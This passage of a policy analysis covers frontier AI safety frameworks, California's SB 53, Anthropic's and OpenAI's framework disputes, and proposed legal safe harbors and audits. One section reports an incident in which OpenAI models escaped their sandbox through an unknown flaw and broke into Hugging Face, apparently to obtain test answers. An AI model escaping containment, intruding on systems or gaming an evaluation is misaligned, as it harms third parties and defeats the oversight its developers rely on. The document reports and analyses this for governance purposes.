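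The separation may even have preserved some ambitious text, because Anthropic's lawyers might have softened many sentences in the policy if California could have fined the company for breaking any of them. But the state can't easily enforce the stronger promises. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it publicly dropped its best-known commitment, which was in the voluntary policy.

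### What version 3.0 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and to stop if it couldn't. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends much more than it promises to do itself. If a model could help experts create a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

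Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

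Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about. An outsider would also struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken either promise without knowing what evidence the company had about its rivals' unreleased models.

Other parts of the new version are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The policy defines "highly capable" partly as being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic therefore made firm promises about procedure while weakening its promise about the outcome. It also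 publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main explanation is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. It also says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough.

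Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. In a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

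In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI cautiously welcomes the change, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments Anthropic won't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports and roadmaps.

None of these explanations mentions legal liability, but that is only weak evidence that SB 53 didn't cause the change, since a company might not admit to such a motive. Stronger evidence is that by February, Anthropic had already named a different document as its framework under the law. Keeping the promise to pause would not have exposed it to a fine for departing from that framework, unless a court treated the two documents as one. Anthropic may still have worried about private lawsuits, where even a voluntary policy can be evidence.

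### The clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI soon faced an accusation that it had broken SB 53. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework.

A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. These safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

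OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version of the framework.

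The two readings lead to opposite results:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because OpenAI had no evidence of long-range autonomy |

The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards of this kind. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and wrote that this would not prevent harm in the way a formal safeguards report on internal use would require.

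Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The California State Assembly analysis lists Encode among SB 53's sponsors, so the group is not a neutral observer.

### How strong was OpenAI's defense?

OpenAI's reading has a plausible safety rationale, since a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research undetected. But the rule was difficult to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI, by its own account, had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

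The other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In another of Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

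OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not found evidence of it. If it had been as cautious about the autonomy condition as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The framework's structure also counts somewhat against OpenAI. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the version in dispute, listed long-range autonomy as a research category, for which the company was still developing threat models and tests. OpenAI's reading therefore made a required safeguard depend on a capability that the framework gave no way to measure. OpenAI could have intended this, but readers had little reason to expect it.

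If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, good faith would not excuse OpenAI's departure from its framework. If the court found the clause ambiguous, it might look for evidence of what OpenAI meant in April 2025, as the appeals court did with the garment unions' contracts. Drafts or emails from that time mentioning long-range autonomy would help OpenAI considerably. If the autonomy condition first appeared in early 2026, it would look more like an excuse.

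OpenAI described its note as an explanation of what the company had always meant, so by its own account it had made no change that SB 53 required it to publish and justify. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Only the attorney general can sue under this part of the law, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court. The case shows how an ambiguous clause can protect a company, but OpenAI wrote the clause months before California adopted the penalty.

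### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test raised the question of long-range autonomy again. The company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models, which included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

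OpenAI's models reportedly operated by themselves for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's framework seems to have required those safeguards, even under the interpretation the company had defended in February.

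Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level that triggers the framework's halt on development. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that OpenAI could argue that the models hadn't shown they could exploit the most severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

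SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to California, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law requires developers to report incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes this type of safety evaluation. Before passing the bill, the legislature had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. OpenAI still disclosed its role, after Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

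OpenAI promised in February to clarify the disputed clause, but in August it was still preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A future dispute about SB 53 may depend instead on the separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

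On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed two additions. Developers would have to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. They would also have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

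This suggests that developers don't always want the fewest possible obligations. OpenAI had just adopted controls of this kind, which it said had delayed its research. A law that required them of every developer would reduce the advantage of competitors that had not adopted them. It would also set a common minimum, leaving each developer less freedom to choose its own promises.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. This advantage would be limited if the new rules kept SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts most start-ups from the law's main duties. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking responsible, because its models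 had hacked another company a month before it made the request.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google faced a dispute much like OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework commits it to new evaluations when an updated model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said the mode ran on, had scored 31.1%.

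When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google said that its existing evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied. It later said that its further tests had confirmed the model was safe to release. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is plausible but unproven, and a large gain on one reasoning test doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more dangerous. Because terms like "meaningful" and "material" are open to interpretation, Google could decide for itself whether new evaluations were needed.

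xAI had written a much more precise rule. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The exact figure made the apparent breach easy to spot, but it also gave xAI a target that it could satisfy by one percentage point. The coding model came out before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have fined xAI for it under that law.

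The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest source of evidence on revisions, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks and imagines how they could cause harm.

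The Future of Life Institute found that some of the fuller frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. It could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and it found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

The index does not cover Microsoft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a Microsoft policy, but the listing doesn't show whether the company rewrote it for California.

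### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile endorsed having the option to slow or pause development collectively, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a collective pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if many well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals don't define what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

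The institute is an advocate as well as an evaluator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long favored aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of its seven-person panel share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the SB 53 sponsor that disputed OpenAI's reading of OpenAI's own framework. The institute's advocacy is a reason for caution about the grades, but it casts less doubt on the central finding because Anthropic's own policy confirms that Anthropic made the change.

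The finding groups changes made before the law with changes made after it. OpenAI added its exception for competition in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, while Anthropic dropped its promise eight weeks after the law took effect. The four retreats therefore can't all be counted as responses to SB 53.

### How much did the law cause?

Competition best explains the weaker promises to pause. Anthropic gives it as the main reason, and OpenAI wrote it into its framework before the law existed. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted even earlier, in July 2024, that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. A pause could cost a leading developer far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. That fine is tiny compared with OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion.

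Some of the numbers are missing because the tests are immature. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a rule to use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities during testing, along with a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and dangerous ones. It said specific methods became outdated and the science could not support a precise margin. This explanation is weaker for the promise to pause, because a company can promise to stop when it lacks adequate safeguards without knowing exactly which test it will use.

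The law could still have influenced these earlier changes, because companies may rewrite documents when they expect a law to pass. SB 1047, for example, had come close to becoming law in 2024. A researcher who treated all changes before January 2026 as unaffected by legal risk could miss some of the effect. Anthropic's support for SB 53 makes it less likely that the company rewrote its documents in anticipation of the law, though a company can support a law and still prepare carefully for it.

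The clearest effect of California's SB 53 was to make companies write separate documents for regulators. Anthropic said it had published its compliance framework for SB 53, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing its own in May. Separate documents let a company keep ambitious language in one and accept legal duties in another, though this doesn't prove that either company wanted to escape its voluntary promises. If more developers do the same, comparing successive versions of a single framework will miss the most important change, which is how companies divide promises and legal duties between documents.

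SB 53 is also a weak test because it required little rewriting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. European rules were taking effect at about the same time, so a fuller framework in 2026 may be due as much to them as to SB 53. There is also no good comparison group, because the four companies in the nine-company index that SB 53 seems least likely to have influenced, Mistral and three Chinese developers, have no published frameworks.

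A safe harbor would give developers much more reason to dispute wording. Under SB 53, OpenAI's narrow reading of one clause might save it a few million dollars. If Illinois had enacted SB 3444 and GPT-5.3-Codex had then caused a disaster large enough for the bill to cover, the same reading could have helped decide whether OpenAI was immune from claims of more than $1 billion.

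## Ways to stop a safe harbor from rewarding weak specifications

A legislature that offers a safe harbor can try to stop developers from earning it with a weak specification. Most of the remedies below are proposals or laws that have barely taken effect, so the case for them rests mainly on their wording and on experience in other fields.

| Remedy | Problem it targets | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
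| Content floor | Narrow or vague text | Developers write to the minimum, or the minimum goes out of date |
| Audit of conformance | Broken promises | A weak document passes easily |
| Review of the document | Weak text of any kind | The reviewer lacks expertise or independence |
| Private certifiers | Slow or inexpert government review | Developers pick the most lenient certifier |
| Presumption or reduced damages | An excessive reward for weak text | The reward is still too large, or too small to interest anyone |
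| Rules on change | Quiet withdrawal of promises | Developers promise less at the start, or reinterpret the text |
| Protection for disclosure | Fear of testing and publishing | Companies use it to keep evidence from victims |

### Content floors

California's SB 53 shows why a minimum standard for content matters. A framework with a page of generalities on each of the law's ten required subjects would probably pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that a company could even publish a framework stating, in effect, that it does nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This may be slightly overstated, since the attorney general could argue that such a document doesn't describe an approach to the required subjects.

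The legislature considered a firmer requirement than the one it enacted, which requires developers to describe how they approach thresholds and mitigations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments that the bill's author accepted in July 2025 would have made developers state the actions they "will take" when a model reaches each threshold. Developers would still have chosen the thresholds and actions, but they would have found it harder to write only that they "may" respond.

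Someone also has to keep the minimum standard up to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set standards, partly by selecting the best practices from companies' own commitments. TechNet, a technology trade group, prefers established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Those bodies have more experience, but the 30-degree limit for inclined sleepers illustrates the risk of relying on committees in which manufacturers have strong influence.

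Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. They also expect companies to aim for whatever a standard measures, even where that differs from safety. They propose keeping the goals fixed and letting the methods change. They mention, without endorsing it, a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private institutions find efficient ways to stay below it. Setting that maximum would be difficult in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number.

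For now, a minimum standard could be much stricter about procedure than about risk levels. It could require each developer to name the person who can halt a release, the test it will run and the score that would trigger a response, while letting the developer choose the score. This would rule out specifications that promise only "appropriate testing", but it would still allow a very lenient score.

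A low floor with full immunity could even weaken specifications, as the economic models predicted. If the law protected any promise of at least 200 test cases, Larkfield could cut its promise from 1,000 to 200 without losing protection.

### Audits against a weak document

Suppose Larkfield promises 1,000 test cases and runs 900, while a competitor promises "appropriate testing" and runs 50. An auditor who checks only whether each company kept its promise would report a deviation only at Larkfield, even though Larkfield ran 18 times as many tests. Customers might conclude that the competitor is more careful, and Larkfield's lawyers would probably suggest promising less the next year.

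Illinois will soon require audits much like this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in 2028.

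The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for frameworks and related disclosures, and explain any material deviation. These requirements include following the framework and covering ten subjects, almost the same as California's, so an auditor could object to a framework that never mentioned cybersecurity. But the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough.

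The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do the job. This may be the most useful part of the audit, because developers have the least excuse for vague commitments on governance.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits make the state more likely to learn of a broken promise, so without stricter minimum requirements, they also give developers more reason to avoid firm promises.

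SB 315 prevents weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. A developer can comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require equivalent audits. Morrison Foerster notes that the California and New York laws have no such condition.

California once considered an audit that would have addressed vagueness directly. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030 to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was not "stated clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied". The auditor would have flagged a promise of "appropriate testing" even if the developer had run a million cases, but would not have flagged a clear promise to run 50.

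Few people would have seen the finding, because only a summary would have gone to the attorney general, whose public report would have been anonymized. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 as the start date for audits to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that amendments in early September removed the requirement. New York's audit requirement did not survive either.

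Illinois adopted audits but did not include the question about clarity. Adding it would probably take little extra work, because an auditor already has to work out what each promise means before checking whether the developer kept it. The first audits are more than a year away, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes that period as time to build the necessary expertise.

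### Reviewing the document itself

Letting a reviewer reject weak documents addresses the problem more directly. In the earlier worked example, the strict specification became Larkfield's cheapest choice when a reviewer refused protection to about one weak specification in three. The FDA can reject manufacturers' plans for updating AI devices, but no AI law in the United States clearly gives an agency similar power over safety frameworks. New York's new office might gain some through its rules.

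Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with regulations and the industry's best practices. A company could then keep every promise in a weak framework and still receive a poor report. The auditors would choose their own measures of success, because a narrow audit can let a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance".

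One proposal for auditing frontier AI companies defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends the second, which gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A safe harbor that required only "an independent audit" would reward the first level as much as the fourth, so the statute would have to name a level.

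The main obstacle is the lack of agreed, detailed criteria for judging a frontier developer. Two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same framework, and the developer would prefer the more favorable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's credentials and check an audit by having a second firm repeat it with the same access. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, but the proposal would also subject those organizations to closer supervision.

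The paper also recommends a safe harbor, but for auditors and researchers instead of developers. An auditing firm is usually far smaller than its client, and might refuse to audit the riskiest models if an honest report could lead to a ruinous lawsuit. The safe harbor would cover good-faith work under disclosed rules if the auditor followed best practices and handled sensitive information responsibly. It would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have covered.

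They are much more cautious about shielding developers. They think the case for it is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even best practices could not plausibly have prevented. On that view, a developer might deserve protection if a terrorist defeated excellent safeguards, but not if its own prescribing assistant missed an overdose. They argue that a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

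### Private certifiers and California's SB 813

California has spent two years deciding how much legal protection a private certificate should earn. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill through its successive versions:

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of private approval |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025, as proposed | A defense to claims for injury and property damage |
| After amendments in 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
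| Law of September 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |

The original version of California's SB 813 told the attorney general to license private organizations, which would certify AI models and applications under the organizations' own plans. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the result near-total immunity, because only intentional misconduct would have defeated it. The immunity would also have covered businesses that used a certified product. The committee imagined a company that noticed serious problems with certified self-driving software but still put the cars on the road, where one killed a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence.

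The bill's provisions for supervising certifiers were also weak. The attorney general would have had to license at least one organization and could not have modified its plan. Each applicant would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of organizations to qualify, including itself.

There is still a reasonable case for private certifiers, and for having several. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency, while independent experts could revise their standards as they learned. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for preserving flexibility and market incentives, but urged caution about who would do the certifying. Competing certifiers could specialize in medicine or cybersecurity,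 and each would have a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests, whereas a monopoly might have little reason to improve.

However, certifiers compete for clients. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a "race to the bottom", and the record of TRUSTe's privacy seals partly supports that prediction.

A developer that shops among certifiers can get a weak specification approved even if each certifier is fairly strict. Suppose each one rejects half of the weak specifications it sees, and a developer can apply to three of them in secret. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject a weak specification only 12.5% of the time. For all three to reject it a third of the time, each would have to reject about 69% of weak specifications. Shopping would help somewhat less than this because the certifiers would see the same flaws, so their decisions would not be fully independent.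 A public register of every application, including rejected and withdrawn ones, would make shopping harder, as would having the state assign the certifier.

The final law has neither. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", on matters such as expertise and conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to use these organizations. An organization may charge a developer market rates, but its payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organizations that ignore proper standards or misrepresent their work.

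An earlier version would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a separate bill to enroll AI auditors with the state, but the enacted version does not have that condition. Because an audit no longer guarantees anything in court, a developer has less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire one at all. California may now learn whether the trust of customers and government buyers is enough of a reward, as the committee had suggested it might be.

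### Smaller rewards

The wording that California finally chose is close to how courts usually treat evidence of compliance, but a presumption gives developers more protection. Under the 2025 amendment to SB 813, an injured person could have overcome the presumption with evidence that the court found contrary to it. Although that sounds fairly easy, the Texas car cases show that a court can make a presumption much harder to disprove, so the statute should state what evidence is enough. For example, proof that the developer's specification ignored a well-known risk could defeat the presumption automatically.

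Another option is to reduce damages by a fixed percentage. The table shows Larkfield's total cost in the earlier worked example if the law reduces damages only when Larkfield conforms to its text:

| Reduction in damages | Strict ($ million) | Vague ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 105 |
| 25% | 69.5 | 80.5 |
| 50% | 59 | 56 |
| 100% (immunity) | 38 | 7 |

The strict text is still cheapest under a modest reduction, though by a smaller margin, but a 50% reduction makes the vague text cheapest. These figures are invented, and a legislature would not know the true break-even point, which is a reason to start with a small reduction.

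A cap on damages removes a developer's financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. If a software error could injure 10 patients or 100, at $1 million each, Larkfield would pay $10 million for either accident under a $10 million cap. A cap is therefore a poor fit for catastrophic risks, where the worst outcomes matter most. A safe harbor that barred only punitive damages would leave the developer responsible for the whole injury.

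Legislatures can also reduce penalties for honest mistakes, which would make ambitious promises less risky. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 set a maximum of $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in serious danger, and gave a first offender 30 days to fix it without penalty. A knowing violation that created such danger could cost $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. Under those rules, Larkfield could promise 1,000 cases without worrying much about a clerical error that left it with 990. A company might label deliberate corner-cutting a mistake, so the state would need access to its internal records.

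### Rules on changing the document

A demanding specification is worth little if the developer can weaken it just before it becomes inconvenient. Illinois and California both require a developer to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can still discard a commitment by publishing an update.

The 30 days also seem to run from the change, so the public may learn of it after the developer has acted. A stricter rule would let a weaker version take effect only, say, 60 days after the developer announced it, and would keep the old version in force for models already in testing. Larkfield then couldn't delete its promise of 1,000 cases in the week before a release. Improvements could take effect immediately. A public archive of earlier versions, as in Ball's draft, would save researchers from reconstructing them.

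The disputes of 2026 suggest how developers might get around such rules. A notice rule would have to cover new interpretations of existing text, such as OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity clause. It would also have to cover voluntary documents, because a developer could otherwise keep its more ambitious promises there, as Anthropic did.

Notice rules may also lead cautious developers to make fewer promises, because a promise that is hard to withdraw is riskier to make. This is another reason to combine notice rules with a content floor, which limits how little a developer can promise.

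### Protecting disclosure without excusing harm

A narrower safe harbor would protect a developer for being open about faults but keep it liable for injuries. The law could stop plaintiffs from seeking punitive damages on the basis of voluntary test results, such as those from Larkfield's $2 million test in the earlier example. This would reward companies for looking for faults. The original SB 813, by contrast, gave businesses that used certified products a reason not to look, because not knowing about a fault would have helped them show that they had not intended any harm.

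SB 315 keeps some disclosures confidential. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or reports of critical safety incidents, through the state's freedom of information law. Confidentiality should make developers less afraid that lawyers will search the reports for potential cases, as they do with the FDA's database. But it also prevents customers and outside researchers from learning from the reports, except through an anonymized annual summary that starts in 2029.

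SB 315 also has California's good-faith exception to the ban on misleading statements, which helps a developer that publishes a specific figure and later discovers an error in its tests. Without the exception, a vague statement such as "we take testing seriously" would be safer for the developer than a specific figure.

Broader protection would invite abuse. If courts could not consider anything in a published safety report, a company could put its most damaging findings there to keep them from juries. A legislature could protect only the report and let plaintiffs obtain the underlying records, but the protection would then help a nervous developer much less. The legislature could also withdraw protection from a company that reported a serious fault and did nothing about it.

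### Developers' objections

The cost argument is strongest for small companies. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) notes that large developers have compliance teams, while smaller ones may be unable to track many states' requirements. It also points to a shortage of qualified auditors. Illinois spares small companies most of this burden with its $500 million revenue threshold. A company of that size can probably afford an annual audit, though the shortage of auditors may make it expensive.

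Secrecy is a harder problem, because the details that would convince an auditor that a safeguard works might also help someone defeat it. SB 315 gives auditors the unredacted documents but lets developers restrict copying and note-taking or require auditors to read them on the company's premises. The public version can leave out trade secrets and security details, so its readers have to trust that the auditor saw everything important, which Brundage and colleagues regard as one of the hardest things to guarantee.

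Industry groups complain both that rules are too rigid and that they are too vague. The California Chamber of Commerce said that SB 813 lacked objective criteria for terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk". That was a fair criticism, since nobody can be confident of complying with an undefined standard. But developers prefer flexible wording in their own frameworks, which makes it just as hard for everyone else to tell what compliance requires. TechNet worried that emphasizing public disclosure would lead to neglect of internal testing and safeguards, and AI Frontiers similarly warned of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer products.

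### The case for having no safe harbor

The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed SB 813's shield altogether. They argued that courts already decide whether a company acted reasonably and can consider whether it followed good standards. A developer could cite a certifier's rigorous standards in its defense, they said, but injured people should not lose their claims because a certifier's standards were inadequate. These lawyers benefit from lawsuits, but their description of the law matches what Hurwitz and Lu found in the cases.

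A coalition of technology and children's groups also argued that if legislators want developers to meet safety standards, they can require it, as they do for other dangerous products, without offering immunity in return. Illinois took this approach when it adopted SB 315 and left SB 3444 in committee.

One objection to relying on ordinary liability is that it gives developers little guidance in advance. According to AI Frontiers, judges may lack the expertise to make decisions that shape the technology, and norms of reasonable care are still forming. This supports clearer standards, and perhaps a modest presumption in favor of developers that meet them. It gives less support for protecting developers that follow their own specifications, because an unreviewed specification shows a court only what the developer chose to promise, which may differ from what a careful developer would have done.
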